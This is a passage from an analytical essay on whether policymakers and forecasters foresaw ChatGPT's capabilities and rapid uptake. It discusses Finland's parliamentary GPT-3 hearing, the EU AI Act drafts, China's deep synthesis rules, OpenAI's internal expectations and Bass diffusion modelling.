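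Linturi and Kuusi listed 200 professions of the future and 100 legislative objectives that would make it easier to adopt the new technologies. They gave lawmakers a lot of work, mostly changing old rules that stood in the way of useful inventions. They paid less attention to the possibility that an invention would alarm voters and lead them to want new rules.

In 2018 the committee sought a second opinion on that by commissioning a report on the social tensions that fast technological change might create. Professor Toni Ahlqvist, who wrote it, asked whether people would one day need a real-time "identity provider" to check if they were talking to a real person, a robot, an avatar or an algorithm. He also asked what would happen if people became addicted to virtual worlds. He did not forecast either development, but a year before GPT-2 he was asking politicians about the effects of machines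 that converse, which most technology reports of the time did not do.

### GPT-3 before a parliamentary committee

GPT-3 came to the committee's attention through a discussion of national security. While the members were preparing a statement on Finland's foreign and security policy, experts told them that AI based on GPT-3 could already produce text and conversation in several languages in real time. The experts added that such systems were not far from holding millions of conversations on social media at once, with people who would find it hard to tell that they were talking to a machine. (The Finnish text of the foreword refers to texts that seem intelligent and to snippets of conversation. The English translation drops both qualifications.)

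The committee then asked for closer analysis of a long list of security issues. The first was the combination of AI and social media, which it said could create a new and difficult disinformation environment. The list went on to include cyberspace, virtual currencies, space technology, autonomous weapons, biological threats, the growing power of global corporations, food security and supply chains. A minister who read it would have found a correct warning about language models alongside about ten other subjects, all of them reasonable concerns in 2021.

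In the spring of 2021 the members asked Linturi to arrange a demonstration of GPT-3, which took place in a remote meeting. He prepared two characters by describing them to the program in ordinary language. One was an expert who cared about sustainable development and the other was an entrepreneur excited by technology. The politicians asked written questions, watched the answers appear on their screens and discussed them aloud. Although the characters drew on the same source material, their answers were very different.

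In a press release, the committee said it might have been the first parliamentary committee in the world to consult an AI in a hearing. According to its statement of 5 May 2021, members consulted the AI itself about sustainable development. Seventeen Finnish politicians from eight parties took part in the final deliberation on that statement. They therefore had good reason to know, about 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, that a machine could hold a conversation on policy.

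The demonstration differed somewhat from what the public would see in November 2022. Linturi had practised with the characters beforehand, and some members had sent him questions early so that he could try those too. The book's appendices contain these rehearsals. The demonstration showed what GPT-3 could do with an experienced user, but not how useful such a program would be to someone who just opened a web page and typed, because the training behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT had not yet produced a public model.

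The committee's ideas about how people would use the technology are the most interesting part for the question of adoption. In the May statement it described two main uses. One was the hostile use on social media that the security experts had warned about. The other was as an aid to foresight itself, and for this the committee's experts had five suggestions:

- finding weak signals in large collections of data, such as patent databases
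- sorting and grouping observations automatically
- condensing a large number of possible futures into a few scenarios
- watching for events that would show a scenario was coming true
- suggesting odd connections between ideas, to stimulate human experts

The last suggestion was based on the idea that a program that doesn't understand its own words may link ideas that a person would keep apart. All five are jobs for professionals. The statement also has a general sentence on AI's benefits for health, safety, wellbeing and competitiveness, but no estimate of how many citizens might want to talk to such a program themselves, or when.

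By 2022 the committee had moved closer to that idea. In the foreword to the book, it proposed that the EU centre its AI policy on "supporting intelligence", meaning services that make people's lives easier. Citizens would be active users of AI who could choose and develop services for their own needs, and speakers of small languages could use them too. This is a fair description of how many people came to use chatbots, but it was a recommendation, and people often recommend things because they don't expect them to happen by themselves.

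In the foreword, the committee also warned that AI was difficult or even impossible to define, and feared that regulating it would repeat a problem with genetic engineering law. Lawmakers had written definitions in the early 1990s without a way to deal with new techniques, and in the 2010s officials had to apply those definitions to gene editing, which had not existed when the law was passed. The EU's draft AI Act ran into a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI. The committee had anticipated how an AI law might fail, but not that a single product would make the failure obvious.

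In 2020 the committee had commissioned a study of how foresight reports had dealt with pandemics, data breaches and other recent troubles. Finnish and international reports turned out to have anticipated these risks quite thoroughly, but the knowledge did not reach the people who could use it, or did not lead them to act. The committee may have liked this conclusion, since it implies that governments should listen more to bodies like itself. Some experts wanted the committee to have a standing like that of the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, so that others would have to ask its opinion on matters with a large effect on Finland's future. They also asked whether other committees and the government paid enough attention to its work.

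### Megatrends in Brussels

The EU's foresight work relied much more on megatrends, which are large, slow, measurable changes. In ESPAS's *Welcome to 2030*, a chapter of Gaub's 2019 report, the most prominent are climate change, demography, urbanisation, economic growth, energy consumption, connectivity and geopolitics. The chapter includes a rule for judging them: "The longer the data trail, the more reliable the trend."

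This is sensible advice for population figures, which change slowly, but it will always make a new technology look unreliable because it has little data. In April 2019 the public record on GPT-2 covered only two months. An analyst who wanted to include it would have had to argue from a weak signal, which would have required a different standard of evidence from the rest of the chapter.

The Finnish committee's experts made much the same complaint about the Commission's Strategic Foresight Report of September 2020. The Commission had organised it around resilience, which it divided into social and economic, geopolitical, green and digital dimensions. One expert observed that the Commission had not mentioned the importance of weak signals and had covered only clear megatrends. Others thought the themes looked like political decisions rather than products of the foresight work. The Commission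 also planned "dashboards" of indicators to track each country's resilience, and the experts worried that officials would overlook any weak signal missing from the dashboard at the start.

In Finland, ministries first produce a joint picture of possible futures without political guidance, and the government then picks the themes it considers most important. The Finnish committee concluded that the EU had skipped the first stage and gone straight to picking themes. If the committee is right, a subject like GPT-3 could get into the Commission's report only by fitting a priority that politicians already had.

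This criticism should be read with some caution. The committee also argued that the EU should use Finland's experience, so it had a reason to find the Finnish model superior. The Commission had also meant the 2020 report to start a series, and by spring 2021 it was already preparing the next one, on strategic autonomy. But the criticism is dated 5 May 2021, well before ChatGPT, and it came from a committee that had just tested GPT-3. It describes a real way an institution can employ foresight staff, publish every year and still be slow to notice a new kind of software.

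### Whether long-range reports should be expected to mention chatbots

People who write long-range reports can fairly reply to much of this that they weren't trying to predict products. The foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* says the report aims to give policymakers a framework for thinking early in each administration, not to make a specific prediction. The introduction to the 2019 report by ESPAS goes further: "Foresight is much more about shaping the future than predicting it." Linturi and colleagues say that one can anticipate only the crude, basic features of change over 20 years.

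Leaving product names out of a foresight report is sensible, because a report meant to last four years or more will age badly if it is full of them. If the National Intelligence Council had devoted a page of its 2021 report to GPT-3, that page would have been out of date within two years, while the passages on ageing populations would still have been useful. Readers of these reports also have to make decisions about pensions, power stations and armies, which depend more on slow trends than on the next product release.

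The defence is strongest for adoption. None of these authors set out to estimate how many people would use a new website in its first months, and such an estimate would be unusual in a report on the next two decades. Its absence is therefore almost no evidence that rapid uptake would have surprised them.

The argument that foresight reports cover broad changes rather than individual products is less convincing for capabilities. Software that can write and converse on nearly any subject is a broad change in what machines can do, comparable to the arrival of cheap sensors or gene editing, and these reports discuss such changes at length. The Finnish committee described it without relying on a brand name, as AI that could hold millions of conversations at the same time. That description is still fairly accurate, although GPT-3 is now outdated.

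The long horizon isn't a complete excuse either, because a report on the next 20 years also covers the next two. The National Intelligence Council was specific about the near future when it had figures. The same technology chapter cites estimates that the number of objects connected to the internet would rise from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. It also suggests that biotechnology could affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040. The AI section has no comparable number, and its main expectations are for 2040. Figures for connected devices were probably easier to find, since many firms sell such forecasts, but the scaling curves and GPT-3 test scores were also public, and an analyst could have quoted them just as easily.

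The Commission's annual reports are harder to defend on these grounds than a report that comes out every four years. A chapter finished in 2019 had to leave GPT-3 out, but an annual series exists partly to add new developments. Each report can cover the previous year's surprises if its method allows for looking for them.

The Finnish committee followed both long-term trends and current events. It kept its list of 100 technologies, which had a horizon of 2037, when GPT-3 appeared. Between editions it held hearings, issued short statements and commissioned books on particular subjects, and its members learned about GPT-3 from this faster work. A country's politicians can therefore know about language models even if its long-range report doesn't mention them. You can't tell what Finnish politicians knew from the 2018 study alone, and the same could be true of other countries whose analysts wrote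 private notes to ministers.

After ChatGPT's release, ESPAS repeated in the foreword to its 2024 report, *Global Trends to 2040*, that foresight studies do not predict the future. The Finnish committee changed its method. In 2021 it had proposed that the EU develop AI tools for foresight, and in 2026 it published *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), a new list of 100 technologies that it called the first "AI-assisted" edition.

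## What legislators, regulators and advisers had already noticed

Outside the foresight units, diplomats in Brussels and regulators in Beijing were writing laws about AI before ChatGPT, and advisers in Helsinki, Washington and London were telling politicians what to expect from it. Several of them had already dealt with software that answers questions or writes text, which is evidence against the claim that nobody in government saw ChatGPT coming.

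### The AI Act before the launch

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI by intended use into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk, and minimal or no risk. A company selling a program to sift job applications, for instance, would have had to meet the strict requirements for high-risk systems. Chatbot makers would only have had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. People who published deepfakes would also have had to label them, but that rule covered pictures, sound and video, not text.

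The Commission knew about chatbots and saw the main danger as people mistaking them for humans, which was sensible for the customer-service bots of the time. The draft AI Act was harder to apply to a program with no particular intended use. GPT-3 could sift job applications, translate a contract or write a poem, and OpenAI didn't sell it for any one of these in particular.

In 2021, experts advising Finnish politicians on the draft noticed that the risk of an AI system depends on the customer, whom its maker may not even know. *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021), the Committee for the Future's opinion on the EU's digital plans, includes their example of a company that uses AI to predict when trains will pass. A mistake does little harm to passengers who read the times on a screen, but it could kill someone if a driverless car used the same predictions to check that a level crossing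 was clear.

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, had part of the job of fixing this. Member states take turns holding its presidency for six months, and three presidencies in a row rewrote the provisions on general-purpose AI.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | Outside the law, unless combined with a high-risk use |
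| 13 May 2022 | French presidency | Inside the law if it may be used for high-risk purposes |
| 19 October 2022 | Czech presidency | Inside the law, with revised definitions |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | A separate part of the law |

The Slovenian presidency wrote its text after 18 member states had sent written comments. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, it was due to present the text to national delegations on 30 November 2021, exactly a year before ChatGPT came out. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the explanation accompanying the new article. General-purpose systems were those with "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images and speech, generating audio and video, answering questions and translating. Such systems had no "intended purpose" in the sense of the law, so the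 law would not apply to them as such.

Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described this as excluding all general-purpose AI. That is slightly too strong, because the law would still have applied once someone put such a system to a high-risk use. If a recruitment firm had built a hiring tool on GPT-3, the tool would have been high-risk, but OpenAI would have had no duties simply for supplying the model.

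France reversed this less than six months later. Its presidency deleted the Slovenian article and added three new ones, which gave the makers of general-purpose systems some of the duties for high-risk AI if customers might use their systems in high-risk ways. The stated reason, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), was to share responsibility fairly among the companies that contribute to an AI product. The French text also moved the explanation of general-purpose AI from recital 70a to recital 12aa, much nearer the front of the law (Council of the EU, 2022). National delegations discussed the new text on 17 May. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the definition now expressly included open-source software.

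The Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the draft law and worked on what the Commission would do about it. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* reported on a version that delegations were to discuss on 29 September 2022. Another version followed three weeks later, and the law firm William Fry told clients in *Industry Impacts?* that it might be the Council's last.

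The Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that it contained a new Title IA for AI that can serve many different purposes. The Council had already been arguing about the subject for a year, so the position was not a quick reaction to ChatGPT. It left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to such systems.

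The Deccan Herald's claim that ChatGPT "blindsided" EU policymakers is therefore fair to the Commission's proposal of 2021 but not to the Council. The diplomats had understood that one system could do many jobs. They were less precise about language models. The Slovenian list of examples has question answering and translation but not writing, although GPT-3 had been producing convincing news articles since 2020. (The list ends in "etc.", so it didn't rule writing out.)

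The presidencies seem to have pictured general-purpose AI as something one company supplies to another. Their explanations are about the "value chain", the series of firms between the original developer and the final user. OpenAI mostly did business this way in 2021, through its API. With ChatGPT, it offered a general-purpose system directly to the public. The Council's rules could still have covered ChatGPT, but nothing in the explanations suggests that negotiators expected millions of people to start using such a system within weeks. Laws rarely contain such estimates, so this is only weak evidence that the uptake surprised them.

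The EU had no duties on general-purpose AI in force when ChatGPT arrived. The European Parliament, which has to approve EU laws, had not yet settled its position, and legislators rewrote the draft provisions on general-purpose AI in 2023.

### China's rules on "deep synthesis"

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022. Much of the draft is about faces and voices, but it also covers text. It defined deep synthesis as the use of algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and listed six groups of technologies. The first group was text, with three examples: text generation, changing the style of a piece of writing, and "question-and-answer dialogues". These examples are a good description of what ChatGPT would do ten months later. Officials elsewhere could easily have read the draft, since DigiChina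 published an English translation, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), online on 4 February.

A company offering a chatbot under the draft would have had to:

- verify its users' real identities before letting them publish anything
- check both what users typed and what the program produced
- add a mark to the output so that the company could trace it
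- label text from "smart dialogue" or "smart writing" services that imitate a person
- register the service within ten working days of launching it
- carry out a security assessment if a new product could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The regulator attached an explanation of why the rules were necessary. It accepted that deep synthesis met users' needs, but wrote that criminals were using it to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate people to commit fraud. It also cited a Communist Party plan for 2020 to 2025 that called for rules on deepfakes. Before drafting the rules, its staff had visited companies, research institutes and universities to see how the technology was developing in China, but the explanation is almost entirely about misuse.

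According to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), the Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023. The text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) still covers question-and-answer dialogues and smart writing, but it differs from the draft in several ways. Providers must label a chatbot's output only if it might confuse or mislead the public, and nobody may remove the labels. The companies that supply the underlying technology have their own duties, which deals with part of the problem that the Council was discussing in Brussels. The final rules also replace the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan with references to the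 penalties in other laws.

China had binding rules for generated text within six weeks of ChatGPT's release, and regulators had written them without knowing about it. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT's capabilities did not surprise the Cyberspace Administration. It is much weaker evidence that the regulator expected chatbots to become popular, because adding a few words to a legal definition takes little effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators who expected a mass-market chatbot within a year would have listed question-and-answer dialogues 95% of the time. Regulators who didn't expect one might still have listed them 70% of the time, since Chinese companies already ran voice assistants and customer-service bots. Regulators who expected a mass-market chatbot would then be only about 1.4 times as likely to list such dialogues as those who didn't.

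The security assessment is a clever way around this uncertainty because it applies to any product that can influence public opinion, so regulators don't have to predict which one will catch on. But Beijing wrote these rules out of a familiar concern with controlling what people publish online. They don't cover pupils who use a machine to do their homework or workers who lose their jobs to one, and Beijing wrote separate rules on generative AI in 2023.

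### What Finnish politicians heard

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future questioned GPT-3 in April 2021, in the session that Risto Linturi arranged. Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), a press release from 9 April, names the two characters as Muskie and Saara. The members asked mostly about poverty, unemployment, education and sustainable development. The chairman, Joakim Strand, called the session "one of the most interesting meetings ever".

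GPT-3 itself only continued text, so Linturi used a service called Project December to turn it into something one could talk to. He explained how this worked in a statement to the committee, Linturi (2021), in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä* ("The current state and applications of AI, with an emphasis on text-producing and conversational AI"):

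1. Someone writes a description of the scene and the character, much as a playwright would at the start of a scene. Linturi modelled Muskie on Elon Musk and Saara on the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.
2. The user types a question. The service sends GPT-3 the description, the question and the beginning of an empty line for the character to speak.
3. GPT-3 continues the text, which fills in the character's line. The user sees only the reply.
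4. With each new question, the service sends the whole conversation again, so that the replies follow on from what came before.

A chat window for a large language model therefore existed 19 months before ChatGPT, though it was much less reliable. In a rehearsal, one of Muskie's answers drifted into illogical praise of Elon Musk, but other replies were more sensible. One member had asked in advance how AI could raise Finland's low birth rate, and GPT-3, writing as Muskie, suggested immigration. When Linturi and a committee adviser pressed for ways to increase births, it answered that the problem was unsolvable. It could also reply to questions in Finnish. Linturi advised the committee to check every answer before trusting it, but thought such conversations could help members prepare better questions for human experts.

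In his statement, Linturi also cited early adoption figures from a news article. Less than a year after GPT-3's release, developers had built about 300 applications on it, which together produced nearly 5 billion words a day. He compared this to 100 million magazine articles a month. These figures measure how much text the applications produced, not how many people used them, and a few companies generating advertisements could account for a lot of words. Still, he told the committee that use was growing quickly and that this was only the beginning.

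He then imagined the consequences if later versions of GPT-3 produced 10 billion individual articles a day towards the end of the 2020s, roughly 3,000 times the rate he had just reported. Mass media would be dead, he wrote, and so would social media, because most of those talking there would be artificial. People would get their information from their own AIs and from humans they met in person. Anyone could use AI to write a complaint to a public authority citing every relevant law and EU directive, and officials might receive more complaints than they could read.

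This scenario went well beyond the usual warnings about foreign propaganda, since it included heavy use by ordinary citizens and serious trouble for public institutions. But Linturi introduced it with an "if" and placed it in the second half of the decade. His fairly cheerful recommendations were that Finland should take the easiest benefits as fast as possible, make sure that AI developed abroad worked in Finnish and Swedish, and keep experimenting.

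The committee kept experimenting. *The status and uses of discursive AI*, an entry on the website of EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology offices, describes a project that ran from April to December 2021 and looked at fake humans on social media and AI as a foresight tool. At the World Summit of the Committees of the Future in 2022, politicians watched an animated speaker deliver a speech that GPT-3 had written. Linturi (2022), in *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*, told them that he had made the speech, the illustrations and the animated speaker with three publicly available products, one for each.

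The clearest forecast of mass use is in the committee's 2021 opinion on the AI Act. An unnamed expert complained that the Commission's draft took an old-fashioned view of AI, in which an organisation uses it to provide a service and the citizen is merely a consumer. The expert predicted that anyone would be able to converse with a "supporting intelligence" at work and in daily life, which would broaden people's views and teach them new skills. The opinion also contains a proposal that every EU citizen have a right to a personal assistant of this kind in their own language. The expert behind it said that the software already existed and that the whole of the EU could have such assistants for a fraction of what it spends on public broadcasting.

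Finnish politicians who read the whole opinion would have found the prediction that everyone would soon be talking to general-purpose AI, but also the claim that such AI did not exist. The opinion summarises advice from more than 20 experts, many of them professors of computer science, and some of them had a much narrower view of AI. One wrote that each AI is a separate system, trained for a certain task, that can't learn on its own to do anything else. Experts also told the committee that nobody could yet apply a single AI system to many different problems. They said this in 2021, after the committee had watched GPT-3 discuss poverty, unemployment and its plans for the weekend.

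### Washington and London

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that Americans had not yet grappled with how deeply AI would affect them. It said AI would make foreign disinformation more effective through machine-written text and faked images, audio and video, among other means. To counter this, it proposed a government task force and an operations centre staffed around the clock.

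The commission correctly understood what the technology could do, but thought of it mainly as a weapon for foreign states. CSET took the same view in its experiments with GPT-3 two months later. The commission's largest proposals were about competition with China, and included raising non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress adopted a number of the commission's ideas, mainly on defence, research and staffing. None of this prepared senators for questions from voters about a chatbot their children were using. Jack Clark's tutorials for lawmakers still drew only a few aides in this period, so the commission's interest in AI evidently hadn't spread far through Congress.

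In its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence whose goals don't match those of humans. Few governments said this publicly at the time. It assigned the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate work on such risks across departments.

This was foresight about capability, but it concerned more distant systems than ChatGPT and was not enough on its own to predict what would happen in the next 15 months. A minister could accept all of it and still think that general AI was a problem for a later government. The US National Intelligence Council's chart of that year had left a similar gap between spam filters and human-like machines, which is where GPT-3 belonged.

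### Whether the knowledge reached people who could act

If only a few enthusiasts in government had known about language models, one would expect them to have had no influence on policy. Finland fits that description best. Its parliament's Committee for the Future had seen more of GPT-3 than perhaps any other group of politicians, but its main power is to advise. It sent its opinion on the AI Act to the Grand Committee, which handles the parliament's EU business, so what it learned from Linturi's demonstration could at least have reached the negotiations in Brussels. But readers would have had to pick out the important parts of the opinion from long passages on data sharing, stock-market values and digital identity.

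In China, the people who had studied the technology also wrote the rules. Knowledge of it was hardly isolated in the EU either. Within months of the warnings in the August 2021 consultation, the topic was under negotiation in the Council, one of the two bodies that make EU law.

The Council's work showed less foresight. Negotiators could spend months on the article about general-purpose AI without ever trying GPT-3, because they were arguing about which company should carry a legal duty. The Council first proposed exempting the makers, which suggests little alarm. *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022) found that the Slovenian text left much of the Commission's proposal unchanged, despite some significant shifts. The later French and Czech versions gave general-purpose AI more weight but still treated it as one difficulty among many.

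Officials in all these places understood fairly well what the software could do, and the Chinese and American ones had thought hard about misuse. The documents contain far less about use by the general public. Only the Finnish opinion includes a clear prediction that ordinary people will talk to a general-purpose AI at work and at home, and that forecast has no date and takes up one paragraph on page 22. Linturi may well have written the opinion himself. The same term, "supporting intelligence", appears in a later expert statement published by the Parliament of Finland (2021), whose writer mentions having described the GPT-3 experiment for the committee. If Linturi did write the opinion, the scenario of 10 billion articles a day and the forecast of an assistant for everyone came from the same futurist and are not independent observations.

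## Whether the speed of public uptake could have been foreseen

ChatGPT's servers crashed within hours of the launch, while the researchers who had built it were asleep. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the crash to a surge of users in Japan. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users.

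The best-known figure came two months later, when Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that the investment bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million users in January. That would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

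### How good the early figures are

The figure of one million users came from OpenAI, the only organisation able to count its accounts. Brockman didn't define "user", so the figure may include people who signed up, tried ChatGPT once and never came back.

UBS had to estimate ChatGPT's monthly users from outside data. It used figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, which put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. To turn daily visitors into monthly users, an analyst has to know how often people return. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million daily visits, which could have come from 100 million people visiting on about four days each, or from only about 30 million visiting on 13 days each.

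The Verge reports "more than 30 million users" after two months, which is close to the lower figure. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) gives a much lower estimate of just over 5 million. That is hard to reconcile with Similarweb's count of 13 million different visitors in a day, even if some people used both a phone and a laptop. Forbes may have made its estimate earlier in the winter.

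The comparison with TikTok and Instagram is also loose. People had to install those apps, while ChatGPT was a website, and on a busy day some visitors saw only a notice that it was at capacity. Digital Trends noted that Threads, a social network from Meta, broke the record a few months later, though it had the advantage of letting people join with their Instagram accounts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether ChatGPT had 30 million or 100 million users by the end of January. Both numbers are far above what OpenAI had expected, so the difference hardly affects whether the uptake was surprising.

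### What OpenAI expected

Before the launch, OpenAI's employees guessed in an internal poll how many users ChatGPT would get. According to The Verge, most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and when someone suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. A passage from The Atlantic, quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the first week's total in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may or may not describe the same contest. In either version, nearly every guess proved too low by a factor of ten or more within five days.

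The guesses are good evidence that ChatGPT's adoption was a surprise. OpenAI's staff had the finished product in front of them, so underestimating what it could do can't be why they underestimated its uptake.

The company's behaviour was consistent with the guesses. It launched ChatGPT shortly before the winter holidays. Nick Turley, who runs the product, says he would never have done that had he known how big it would be. The company also hadn't set aside enough computing power and, according to Forbes, had to move some of the load onto the supercomputer it used for training new models. It would probably have arranged more servers if it had expected millions of users.

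OpenAI's low expectations had several causes. Its co-founder John Schulman told Manke, in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that nobody there was very excited about ChatGPT because they had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who use these models all day forget how surprising they are to everyone else. OpenAI also saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, according to OODA Loop's summary of an interview with Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer. Staff debated whether a chatbot was worth their time.

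The trial with friends and family wasn't encouraging either. About 50 people had access, and Liam Fedus recalled that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Schulman remembered 30 or 40 testers who "basically liked it", though none of them raved. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later decided that the daily users had been a sign of lasting appeal, but there were only about five of them. Even if the testers had been a random sample rather than friends and family of OpenAI's staff, the true share of daily users could have been anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

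Some people at OpenAI were more hopeful. Schulman expected ChatGPT to gain a following, and Fedus thought people might really enjoy it. On launch day the chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal" (Willison, 2025). But none of them seems to have expected adoption on this scale. Jan Leike answered "We don't know" when Heaven asked months later what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

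Even a specialist in consumer apps who relied on past launches would have had no reason to predict uptake as fast as ChatGPT's. UBS's analysts were such specialists, and they couldn't recall a faster start in the 20 years they had followed the internet. A specialist might still have guessed better than OpenAI's staff, who were experts in machine learning and had little experience of selling anything to the public.

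### Developer access and the chat window

The main argument that ChatGPT's adoption was the surprise compares it with what OpenAI was already selling. Developers had been able to use closely related models for most of 2022, and the public had hardly noticed. Use rose sharply once OpenAI offered one of these models through a free chat interface. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, says that GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million subscribed users. ChatGPT reached its first million nearly 150 times faster.

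Thompson's figure probably understates demand for GPT-3, because many people used it through other companies' products, such as games and programs for writing advertisements, and may not have known they were using it. GPT-3 was also harder to access than ChatGPT. Until November 2021 OpenAI had to approve each customer, and afterwards people could sign up freely but had to pay once they had used up a small trial credit.

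The chat window also changed what people thought they were supposed to type. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* describes this as a shift from text for the model to finish to a question for it to answer. Far more people have questions than have ever needed a machine to complete half a page of text.

This argument would be weaker if ChatGPT were a much better product than its predecessors. Its makers disagree somewhat about how much its own training improved it. Schulman, who saw little change in raw ability, told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at working out what a user wanted. Fedus said the conversations added to its training had "a big positive impact". Leike said the training taught it to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, to refuse some requests, and not to claim abilities it lacked. Schulman told Manke that it also made things up a little less often, which may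 have put it "slightly above threshold".

A small improvement could matter a lot if there is such a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that newcomers ask five questions and leave for good after the first useless answer. A model that gives useful answers 70% of the time keeps 17% of them (0.7^5 is 0.17), while one that gives useful answers 90% of the time keeps 59%. Better training would then more than triple the number who stay, but that is far too small an effect to explain how a product could gain users 150 times faster.

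Products that had only some of ChatGPT's advantages didn't become very popular:

- Project December, the service that Linturi used for his demonstration in Helsinki, had put a chat window on GPT-3 by early 2021, but without the training on human feedback.
- InstructGPT had that training from January 2022, but OpenAI offered it to developers rather than as a free chatbot for the public.
- OpenAI showed a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference in the spring of 2022. The Verge reports that it "generated virtually no buzz", but the audience could only watch.

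The enormous demand seems to have depended on three things together: a model that understood plain requests, an obvious place to type them, and no charge. A forecaster who looked at each separately would have found little sign of that demand, which makes the uptake harder to predict. It also means that outside observers can't completely separate capability from adoption. An official who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 might have expected few users partly because they didn't know how much easier the software had become to use. OpenAI's staff did know, and they still expected only tens of thousands of users.

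### The Bass model

Marketing researchers have a standard method for forecasting how a new product spreads. Frank Bass, an American professor of marketing, published it in 1969 after studying sales of household goods such as refrigerators and televisions. His model assumes that some people try a product on their own initiative, perhaps after reading about it, while others copy people who already have it. If M people might eventually use a product and N of them already do, then in each period

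new users = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here p is the chance that someone who hasn't yet adopted the product does so without being influenced by existing users. (It is unrelated to the p in the formula for surprise.) q measures how strongly people imitate one another, and its effect grows with N/M, the share of the market already using the product. The last term, M − N, is the number of potential users who haven't yet adopted it.

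Take a market of 100 million people, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38 a year, which are roughly average values for products that researchers have studied. In the first year nobody has the product yet, so the model gives 0.03 × 100 million, or 3 million new users. In the second year, 3% of the market is already using it:

(0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03) × 97 million = 4.0 million

In the third year, another 5.3 million people adopt the product, for a total of about 12 million. Growth keeps speeding up as more people imitate earlier users, then slows as fewer potential users remain. A chatbot that spread this way after November 2022 would have had about 12 million users by late 2025.

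The model describes many products well once it can be fitted to several years of sales. Before a launch there are no sales, so an analyst has to borrow p and q from similar products and estimate M in some other way. In 2022 it wasn't clear which products were similar to ChatGPT. An analyst could have compared it with a search engine, a social network, a writing program or a toy, and each would have given a different forecast.

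Even ChatGPT's first few days of real data would have been little help. In the table, three imaginary forecasters agree that q is 0.06 a day but disagree about the size of the market. Each of them chooses p so that the model matches OpenAI's figure of a million users after five days. (The numbers come from a version of the model in which growth is continuous.)

| Size of the market | p, per day | Users after 5 days | Users after 7 days | Users by 31 January |
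|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.018 | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 10 million |
| 100 million | 0.0017 | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 56 million |
| 1 billion | 0.00017 | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 103 million |

Nobody could have told from the number of users after a week which forecaster was right, even though their forecasts for the end of January differ by a factor of ten. In the first days, few potential users have signed up, so a small market of eager people can produce the same number of users as a huge market of slightly curious ones.

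ChatGPT doesn't seem to have followed any of these curves. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) cites a UBS estimate of 57 million users by the end of December, while the curve for the largest market reaches only about 15 million by then. Imitation may have been unusually strong in those weeks. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of conversations, and he told Manke that people were showing one another how to use the chatbot and getting ideas from what others did. Such screenshots both advertise a product and show how to use it, so q could have been very high in December. It could also have fallen quickly once the novelty wore off, but the basic Bass model treats q as constant and assumes that nobody who adopts a product stops using it.

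### What earlier products suggested

ChatGPT's developers considered chatbots unpromising and, The Verge reports, saw "no successful precedents". Some earlier releases had failed publicly. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in the United States, and journalists soon got it to insult the company's chief executive and repeat false claims about the 2020 election. In November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew the public demo three days later because it produced false research.

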